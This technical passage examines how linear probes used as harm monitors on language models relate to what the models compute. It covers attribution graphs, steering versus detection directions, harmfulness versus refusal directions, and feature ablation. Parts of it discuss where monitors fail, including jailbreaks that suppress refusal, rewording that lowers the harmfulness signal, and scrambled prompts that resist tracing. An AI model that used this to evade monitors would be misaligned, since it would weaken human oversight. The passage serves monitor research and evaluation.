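To trace the indirect effects, an engineer has to follow signals backwards through the MLPs, which are nonlinear and mix many functions in the same neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a way around this in 2024. They trained transcoders, wider networks that imitate an MLP while keeping most of their units inactive. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output:

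$$\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell) \approx \sum_i f_{\ell,i}\, d_{\ell,i} + b_\ell,$$

where $f_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_{\ell,i}$ the vector it writes. A feature therefore adds $f_{\ell,i}\,(w\cdot d_{\ell,i})$ to the probe's score. In the example, a feature for lock-picking phrases might have an activation of 2 and a projection of 0.4, which accounts for 0.8 of the MLP's 0.9. If 1.5 of its activation arrives from "pick" by way of head A, then "pick" adds 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the score through this feature. That is the 0.6 missing from the direct split.

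Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this idea at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They replace all the MLPs with transcoder features and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. An attribution graph is the resulting map. Its nodes are active features, input tokens and the output being explained, and the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

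$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of $s$ times its linear effect on $t$. Because transcoders are imperfect, the graph also needs error nodes, which supply whatever they failed to reproduce at each layer and token.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore take absolute values, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and sum the strength of all paths between every pair of nodes. If $\tilde A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence is

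$$B = \tilde A + \tilde A^2 + \tilde A^3 + \cdots = (I-\tilde A)^{-1} - I.$$

They keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Attribution graphs usually explain why a model predicts a particular next token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) presents Concept-Targeted Attribution, which explains the probe's score instead. The rest of the procedure is the same, and the resulting graph shows which features raised the score on a given prompt.

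They trained mean-difference probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning (questions that need several steps rather than simple recall). For each concept, they chose a layer near peak accuracy where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, because they thought the model was building the concept there and might only be carrying it forward at later layers. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, this was layer 22.

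For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token. They then removed the nodes that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both, and recorded the probe's new score and how often the most likely next token changed. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, with how often the token changed in brackets.

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only nodes removed | Token-only nodes removed | Shared nodes removed |
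|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only nodes lowered the probe's score by 60% without changing any next tokens, while removing about 347 token-only nodes changed every next token but barely changed the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only nodes lowered the score by less than a third and changed a quarter of the tokens.

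The probe and the next token share a substantial part of their computation, though other parts affect mainly one of them. Removing about 166 shared nodes lowered the toxicity score by 66.0 points, more than the 61.2 points from removing the larger probe-only set, and changed 38% of tokens. For truthfulness, the shared nodes accounted for nearly all of the score. These shared-node results, in the last column, contradict Palit and colleagues' conclusion that the model uses "causally non-overlapping circuits" to represent a concept and to generate text.

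The size of these drops also doesn't show how many verdicts would change, because a score of 41.3 could be above or below the probe's threshold. The reasoning results are even harder to interpret because every test prompt scored negative, meaning the probe registered an absence of reasoning.

On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the token-only nodes changed every next token and barely moved the probes' scores, but removing the other nodes had inconsistent effects on the scores. Removing the probe-only nodes lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10, as expected, yet removing the shared nodes raised it to 0.67. Removing the probe-only nodes moved the sentiment score from −0.47 to +2.40, about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a rise towards zero. There was little to trace for the truthfulness probe, which was only 55.2% accurate. Its graph had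 about 11 probe-only nodes, and removing them had almost no effect.

### What an unchanged next token shows

Part of this result is expected from how the nodes were sorted. A node counts as probe-only when the token's graph leaves it out, usually because its estimated influence on the token was small. Removing such nodes should therefore seldom change the token. For the same reason, removing token-only nodes should seldom change the probe's score, and those in layers above the probe could not have changed it at all. The clean separation mainly shows that the graphs estimated influence well. The result is still informative because it shows how much of the toxicity score came from features with little effect on the next token.

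Palit and colleagues do not report the effect of removing random nodes, the usual control for general damage. Their two exclusive groups partly make up for this. Removing the larger token-only group left the toxicity score almost intact, so deleting a few hundred features does not automatically lower it. But the groups may differ in their layers, token positions and activation strengths, so neither is a proper control for the other.

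The more serious limitation is that the most likely next token is a very narrow measure of behaviour. Its probability can drop from 90% to 50% without another token overtaking it. "I" can also begin both "I can't help with that" and "I can show you how", so a model might start its answer to the burglar with the same word and then comply instead of refusing. Most of these prompts were ordinary sentences or questions, where toxicity or sentiment may barely affect the next word but strongly affect what follows. An unchanged token is therefore no evidence that the model ignores the concept over a whole answer.

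Testing that would require harmful requests and complete answers. The second graph could trace the difference between the logits of a word that opens a refusal and a word that opens a helpful answer. An experimenter would then remove the probe-only nodes at every token while the model writes, and compare the refusal rate with the rate after removing equally many random nodes of similar strength. *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library that Palit and colleagues used to build their graphs, accepts arbitrary directions and chosen logits as targets, so the tracing would need little new code.

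### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

Palit and colleagues also tried to predict a probe's accuracy from the shape of its graph. They calculated 35 statistics, such as the number of nodes and how much of the influence is concentrated in a few of them, and averaged each over 100 prompts for every concept and layer. In Gemma, a regression on these statistics predicted the accuracy of held-out probes with a rank correlation of 0.91 and explained 84% of the variance. Predicting a probe's accuracy from its layer's average across concepts gave a correlation of only 0.08. More accurate toxicity probes had stronger features and more concentrated influence. Popovič and Färber similarly found higher precision for relations whose scores came from fewer heads.

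The figure of 0.91 is probably too optimistic for new concepts. For a single prompt, the graphs at neighbouring layers overlap by about 90% from the early middle layers onwards, so the regression could train on layers 13 and 15 of a concept and be tested on a nearly identical case at layer 14. A harder test holds out a whole concept. In Gemma, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning, but in Llama it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. Subtracting each concept's average accuracy reduced Llama's overall correlation from 0.81 to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero. The graphs in Llama mostly distinguished easy concepts from hard ones.

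The comparison is also mismatched, because the graphs trace the plain mean-difference direction while the accuracies are for a direction corrected for how activations vary together. Palit and colleagues suggest that graph structure could replace a probe as an indicator, but the graph needs a probe direction as its target, and they learned that direction from labelled examples. Anyone who has those examples can measure accuracy directly with far less computation.

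### How well the graph represents the model

The list of features behind the toxicity score is the most useful part of the study for an engineer repairing a monitor. Two features at layer 0 carried most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs, and each occurred in about half of the prompts. Palit and colleagues trained the probe on pairs of toxic and cleaned-up sentences on the same topic, which they expected to isolate the intent to harm. But cleaning up a sentence removes the offensive words, so a probe can separate the pairs by those words alone, and the features suggest that this one largely did.

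This diagnosis is plausible, but cross-layer transcoders may exaggerate the role of early layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a two-layer network built to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but used no second-layer features, so its graph showed one step instead of two. Training encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features, and letting an early feature write to later layers adds a smaller penalty than activating another feature there.

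The researchers' post on LessWrong compares graphs from an open cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B with graphs from separate transcoders for each layer. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the next token came from layers 0 and 1, while in the others it came fairly evenly from across the network. No one knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the even spread could be wrong. But if layer 12 had an intermediate feature for hostile intent, a cross-layer graph might skip it and connect the slurs directly to the probe. Building the graph with both kinds of transcoder would show whether the diagnosis depends on which kind is used. Removing only the two layer-0 features, or replacing the offensive words in the prompt, would test the diagnosis more directly.

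Transcoders also lose part of the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model entirely on its transcoder features, its most likely token matched the original model's on only half of their test prompts, which excluded easy cases. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for the small Qwen3-0.6B, but on prompts from the paper's own tasks. Fidelity therefore has to be measured on the kind of text the monitor will see. Adding the error nodes makes the match exact on any single prompt, but only because they contain everything the features missed. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best transcoder had a replacement score of 0.62, so 38% of the influence from input to output passed through at least one error node.

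Even when the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, its mechanism may differ. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. For this reason, they treat graphs as hypotheses and test them with interventions on the original model. In a trace from layer 22 back to layer 0, such errors can build up over many layers.

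The graph also treats attention as frozen, so it can show that a head carried information about the neighbours to the final token, but not why the head attended to "neighbours'". That matters for harm monitors because Chu and colleagues identified their detection heads by shifts in what the heads attended to. An engineer who suspects that a monitor depends on those heads has to patch them as well as trace the features.

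Disguised requests, which monitors most need to catch, can be the hardest to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its answer. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. A graph of a probe's score could fail the same way on such a prompt. Splitting the score directly by head and token would still work, because it uses the model's actual outputs and needs no transcoder.

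## Why the direction that detects best may not be the one the model acts on

The weights of a probe form a direction in activation space, but the watched model may not represent harm along that direction. Steering is one way to test whether it does. An experimenter adds the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes, for example whether it starts to refuse harmless requests. In several experiments, the direction that detected a property best worked poorly for steering. Part of the explanation is purely statistical, because a good detector also uses features that by themselves carry no information about harm.

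### Features that only cancel noise

A mean-difference probe uses only $\Delta\mu$, the average harmful activation minus the average harmless one. The best linear detector also takes account of how activations vary among requests of the same class. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is a matrix that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the best linear detector is

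$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

Suppose a layer has only two features. The harm feature is higher by 1 on average for harmful requests, but it also rises with technical wording. The jargon feature responds to technical wording alone, so its average is the same for both classes and $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best detector is then

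$$w \propto \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

It subtracts nine-tenths of the jargon feature from the harm feature. The average scores of the two classes are still 1 apart, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 2(0.9)(0.9) = 0.19. For normally distributed scores, AUROC depends on the separation $d'$, which is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

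$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference has $d' = 1$ and an AUROC of 0.76. The best detector has $d' = 1/\sqrt{0.19} = 2.29$ and an AUROC of 0.95.

If harmless requests average (0, 0), both probes have their threshold at 0.5. A harmless technical question about how locks work might be at (1.5, 1.5). The mean-difference probe scores it 1.5, a false alarm, while the best detector scores it 1.5 − 1.35 = 0.15, which is below the threshold. The burglar's chatty message, with almost no jargon, might be at (−0.2, −1.2). The mean-difference probe scores it −0.2 and misses it, while the best detector scores it −0.2 + 1.08 = 0.88 and catches it.

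The best detector relies on the jargon feature, since holding that feature constant would return the detector's AUROC to 0.76. But the feature may play no part in whether the watched model refuses. A large weight on a feature is therefore evidence that the probe uses it, even though the model may well not use it.

The two directions coincide when features are uncorrelated and equally variable. How far they differ in real models depends on the concept and the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the directions given by logistic regression and the mean difference. Their average cosine similarities were 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. The lowest value came from the model in which honest and dishonest examples overlapped most.

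In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether the model would follow the developer's instructions or the user's when the two conflicted. The mean difference and the covariance-adjusted direction were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 in absolute value. The best balanced accuracy was 81% for the mean difference and 97% for the covariance-adjusted direction. Regularisation may partly explain why the papers differ, because a strong penalty on large weights pushes logistic regression towards the mean difference when the classes are balanced.

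### Recovering the pattern from the weights

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated the channels with large weights as the source of the signal. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue. In one of its examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the class as to the channel with all of it.

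Their correction multiplies the weights by the covariance of the activations, $\Sigma_h$, calculated over both classes together:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_h\, w}.$$

In the two-feature example, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the difference between the classes raises the variance of the harm feature to 1.25. The correction gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.44\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

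and dividing by the variance of the score, also 0.44, gives (1, 0). This is the original mean difference. The calculation needs no labels, so an engineer could apply it to a deployed probe whose training data is no longer available. For the best linear detector, it gives the right direction even if harmful requests are rare, provided the traffic has the same within-class covariance as the training data.

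Each entry of the corrected vector $\Sigma_h w$ is the covariance between one feature and the probe's score. Correcting the mean-difference probe, which has weights (1, 0), gives (1, 0.72). The jargon feature gets a large entry even though its weight is 0, because this probe's score rises with technical wording. The corrected vector matches the difference between the classes only if the probe is the best linear detector, and it never shows whether the model acts on those features.

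### Detection and steering on the same scale

To find out where detection and steering each work best, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ applies nearly the full covariance adjustment, and a very large one gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ as a multiple of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-feature example $\tau$ is 1, so $\lambda = \tau$ gives the direction (1, −0.45) and an AUROC of 0.87, while $\lambda = 10\tau$ gives about (1, −0.08) and 0.78. In real models, the smallest $\lambda$ rarely gives the best detector, because there are fewer training examples than dimensions and the full adjustment fits noise in the sample.

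A direction can look good for steering because it disturbs the model more in general. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

$N$ is the set of sentences, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities from $p_0$ to $p_T$. For each model and concept, they set the budget equal to the side effect of a modest push along the mean difference. They then tried six strengths for each direction and interpolated to find its steering effect at that budget.

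The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, the probes had to separate true from false answers, and the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probes classified Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and the steering effect was the change in the odds of a positive word after "Overall, the experience was".

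The table gives the range of $\lambda$, in multiples of $\tau$, over which results were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The last column shows how strongly the direction at $\lambda = \tau$, which is close to the best detector, steered the model compared with the mean difference.

| Concept and model | Best detection | Best steering | Steering effect at $\lambda=\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
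| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 21% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 25% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 76% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 79% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 100% |

The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference, yet the best direction for steering was always closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. A sweep over ten layers in each model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the same direction was best for both detection and steering. The 59 results are weaker evidence than 59 independent ones would be, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and steering hardly worked at some layers. The ordering also held for budgets from a quarter to four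 times the original.

How well a good detector steers is less consistent. In the main experiment, the probes and the steering used somewhat different texts. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, steering still worked best closer to the mean difference in all six cases, but the effect at $\lambda = \tau$ (the last column of the table) changed a lot. For sentiment, it fell to between 22% and 54%. For truthfulness in Gemma, it rose to 130%, mainly because the mean difference steered only a third as strongly as before.

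The statistical argument applies to harm probes too, because it depends only on features being correlated. The percentages can't be carried over, because Sadeghi and Becker did not test harm or refusal. Their closest test used questions that the models couldn't answer. Steering along the mean difference raised the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Steering along the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. Refusing is more like declining to answer than like preferring a true answer, and in this test the probe steered nearly as well as the mean difference in two of the three models. A harm probe could therefore be anywhere from a very poor steering direction to a good one, so an engineer has to measure how well it steers.

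### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may represent that a request is harmful separately from its decision to refuse, so a harm detector and the model's behaviour can involve different directions even without noise. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this separation at two token positions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was the last token of the user's instruction, and the other was the last of the fixed template tokens that follow the instruction and mark the start of the model's turn.

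All three models refused fewer harmful AdvBench requests without the template tokens, with Llama 3's refusal rate falling from 96% to 58.9%. At the last instruction token, the activations of harmful requests that a model wrongly accepted were mostly closer to those of other harmful requests, and the activations of harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to those of other harmless requests. At the last template token, the activations instead grouped by whether the model refused.

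Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the mean difference at the instruction token and the refusal direction as the mean difference at the template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction added and up to 100% with the refusal direction added. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

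To separate the two effects, the researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction should then produce "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction should produce "No". With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

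This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect otherwise. The two tests therefore differ in which tokens were changed as well as in which direction was added. Adding the refusal direction at the end of the input could also directly make the word "No" more likely, whatever the model had concluded about harm.

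A monitor's choice between the refusal and harmfulness directions matters most when the model makes a mistake. A probe along the refusal direction largely predicts whether the model will refuse, so it would tend to miss jailbreaks that suppress refusal and to flag harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. A probe along the harmfulness direction can still catch a request that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues found such cases among jailbreaks that used optimised strings of tokens or role-play templates. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too, in which case this probe would also fail.

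An engineer trying to train a harm probe can easily train a refusal probe by accident. If the model refuses 98 of the 100 harmful requests in the training set and answers all the harmless ones, a perfect refusal detector catches 98% of the harmful requests with no false alarms. Ordinary test data would hardly distinguish it from a harm detector. To tell the two apart, the test set needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, and a layer sweep should report results on these cases separately at each token position.

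The model may also represent harmfulness along more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. Subtracting this category's own harmfulness direction made the model judge requests in the category harmless in every case, compared with 32% of cases for the political campaigning direction and 52% for an average over all categories. A monitor with a single harmfulness direction may therefore do poorly on kinds of harm that were missing from its training data. The researchers observed this weakness in Latent Guard, the monitor they built from the harmfulness signal.

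### What a failed steering test shows

Some researchers treat poor steering as evidence that a model doesn't use what a probe detects. If a model refuses because its activations extend far enough along a direction, adding that direction to its activations on a harmless request should make it refuse. If the model's behaviour stays the same, these researchers conclude that the probe has found information the model contains but doesn't use.

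For small pushes, this argument has a precise form. Let $g$ be the direction to which the behaviour is most sensitive at that layer. A push of length $\alpha$ along a unit vector $u$ changes the behaviour by about

$$\Delta B \approx \alpha\,(g\cdot u).$$

In the two-feature example, suppose the model acts only on the harm feature, so $g = (1, 0)$. A push of length 1 along the mean difference changes the behaviour by 1. A push of the same length along the best detector changes it by only 0.74, because much of that push goes into the jargon feature. If the model also subtracted jargon, with $g = (1, -0.9)$, the changes would be 1 and 1.35. Comparing the two pushes therefore gives some information about which features the model acts on.

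In Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results, Llama's and Qwen's preference for true answers was not most sensitive, at that layer, to the direction that detected truth best. The probe direction at $\lambda=\tau$ had a cosine similarity of at most 0.46 with the mean difference, so if the models had been most sensitive along the probe direction, the mean difference would have had less than half the probe's effect at equal length. Instead, the probe direction had only about a quarter of the mean difference's effect, even though the budget allowed a larger push along it.

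The models may still have used some of the features the probe used. The detector (1, −0.9) steers worse than the mean difference because it mixes a feature the model uses with one it doesn't. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) makes a similar point about probes that predict whether a model's final answer will be right. Such a probe may find a direction that is involved in the model's reasoning but isn't the best one for steering.

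Steering can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model uses the feature, such as a push that is too weak to show an effect or so strong that the test may measure only damage. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised the share of answers that followed the developer's instructions from 13% to 53% by steering with the average of four probe directions, one for each type of conflict. The covariance-adjusted direction separated the cases best but reached only 16%. Even the successful direction caused severe repetition when they pushed harder. With another probe, an automatic check counted 28% of answers as following the developer, but 98% of all the answers were repetition loops.

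The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep of Llama, the best probes for truthfulness had similar AUROCs at layer 10 (0.946) and layer 28 (0.937). But steering along the mean difference raised the preference for true answers, measured as a change in log-likelihood, by 0.455 at layer 10 and only 0.011 at layer 28. Someone who tested only layer 28 might conclude that the model never used the information, when it may already have acted on it in earlier layers. The choice of token positions can also hide an effect, since Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction did almost nothing until they also added it to the template tokens.

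Finally, steering can produce activations that the model would never compute from real text, and its response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. In the example, harm and jargon usually rise together, but a push along the best detector that raises the harm feature by 1 also lowers the jargon feature by 0.9. Allowing for the correlation, this moves the activation 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a push along the mean difference. The best detector is especially likely to produce unrealistic activations because it relies on combinations of features that vary little in real text.

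A failed steering test is more convincing if steering along another direction works in the same setup. For a harm probe, an engineer could steer along the probe's weights, the mean difference and several random directions, using the same layers and token positions and strengths that have the same side effect on unrelated text. If the mean difference produces coherent refusals and the probe does no better than the random directions, the model is probably not acting on the probe's direction at those layers. If none of the directions changes the refusal rate, the test shows nothing about the probe.

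Successful steering also has to be compared with steering along random directions. In Sadeghi and Becker's test with unanswerable questions, random directions raised the share of "I don't know" answers among uncertain errors by 7 points in Llama and 9 in Qwen. Even if a chosen direction had a much larger effect, that would show only that the model can respond to it. To find out whether the model normally does, the engineer has to ablate or patch the direction on real harmful requests.

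## Comparing the probe's features with the model's, one by one

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced an ablation test for whole properties. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

Removing one probe's direction is rarely enough, because a new classifier can often detect the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, removes the directions it uses, and trains another on what remains. This repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. If $W_i$ holds the weights of classifier $i$, the projection $P_i$ satisfies $W_iP_ih = 0$ for every activation $h$.

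Given complete sentences, BERT reproduced about 94% of their words. Removing part-of-speech information lowered this to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so BERT was using that information. A probe could also detect the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but removing this information left word prediction at 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property affected word prediction.

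### Removing all of the property and nothing else

The test works only if the removal is complete, erasing all of the property, and selective, erasing nothing else. The two-feature example from the discussion of steering shows how easily a removal can be incomplete. The best detector in that example was the direction (1, −0.9), with an AUROC of 0.95. Projecting out this direction makes that detector useless, but the harmful and harmless averages still differ, and a new probe reaches 0.63. Projecting out the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves only the jargon feature, which has the same average in both classes, so no linear probe can beat 0.5. An experimenter who wants to remove harm information should therefore not just remove the direction that detects it best.

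INLP tends to fail on selectivity because it removes so many dimensions. To erase grammatical roles such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. When they gave the model the correct roles as extra input and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

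Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Their version of INLP used 779 projections to remove grammatical roles, which left word-prediction accuracy at 8.7%, while 779 random projections left it at 4.7%. This control could not show that the roles mattered, because 779 random directions erase all 768 dimensions and no removal could do more damage. Mean projection, which removes one mean-difference direction per class, needed only 41 directions. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions, which is much clearer evidence that BERT used the roles. The method from *LEACE* (2023), which uses a formula to erase all linearly decodable information about a property in one step, gave similar results.

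An experimenter can also measure completeness and selectivity directly. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate validation probes for the target property and for a property that should stay the same. For a property with $k$ possible values, the completeness of a removal is

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, U),$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's distribution over the values after the removal, $U$ gives every value the same probability, and $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If a probe still gives "harmful" a probability of 90% and "harmless" 10%, then $\delta = 0.4$ and $C = 0.2$. Selectivity $S$ measures how little the validation probe for the other property changes, and reliability is the harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$.

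On BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, giving a reliability of 0.46. A method that used the same classifiers to push activations to the opposite value, such as from singular to plural, scored 1.00 and 0.72, giving a reliability of 0.83. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes had not been trained on activations like those that removal produces. The same problem affects the model, which is a reason to replace a harmful value with a harmless one where possible instead of deleting it.

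Removing a feature at one layer, even completely, may not keep it out of later layers. After Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes at later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers had rebuilt the information from whatever the linear removal had missed.

### Splitting the probe into features

Amnesic probing tests a property as a whole, but a probe's direction may mix features the model uses with ones it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues split a probe into its features and tested groups of them separately. Their test compares features at a single layer, whereas an attribution graph follows them through many layers.

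They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it reply "True" or "False". The probe was the truth direction mentioned in the discussion of layer sweeps, applied at layer 20 to the last token of the prompt. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features rewrites the activation there as

$$h = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b_{\text{SAE}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_i$ is the strength with which feature $i$ fires, $d_i$ its direction, $b_{\text{SAE}}$ a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ the reconstruction error. The probe's score then splits in the same way:

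$$w\cdot h = \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot b_{\text{SAE}} + w\cdot\varepsilon.$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their alignment with the probe, $|c_i| = |w\cdot d_i|$. For the model's side, they defined its margin as $M(x) = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}$ and ranked the same features by how sensitive the margin is to each:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left|\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial f_i}\right|\right].$$

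Changing $f_i$ moves the activation along $d_i$, so this derivative equals $g\cdot d_i$, where $g$ is the direction to which the margin is most sensitive. The two rankings therefore let us compare the probe's weights $w$ with the model's sensitivity $g$, one feature at a time.

From the rankings, the researchers formed groups of equal size. The shared group contains features near the top of both lists. The probe-only group contains the highest features on the probe's list that are not near the top of the model's, and the random group comes from the remaining features. To ablate a group $S$, they subtracted its contribution and let the model continue from the result:

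$$\tilde h = h - \sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i.$$

Subtracting the chosen features leaves the reconstruction error in place, so the model loses only what those features supplied. After each ablation, the researchers recorded the share of statements on which the answer flipped (the margin changed sign) and the relative change in the probe's score. They also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False".

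### Overlap and answer flips

The rankings overlapped only a little, though well above chance. They shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200, about 12% in each case. Two random rankings would share, on average, $N^2/16{,}384$ of their top $N$ features, which is 0.02 for the top 16 and 2.4 for the top 200. Over all features, the rank correlation was 0.10.

The table gives the results of ablating 16 features at a time, averaged over five samples of 600 statements. The researchers tested the whole probe direction in a separate run of the same size. The model still answered only "True" or "False" in the 16-feature tests.

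| Removed at layer 20 | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen with activation strength | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | 100%, by construction |

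Removing the shared features flipped twice as many answers as removing the most aligned ones, although it changed the probe's score less. It also took away less of the activation (5.7% of its length, compared with 13.9%), so the size of the change can't explain why more answers flipped.

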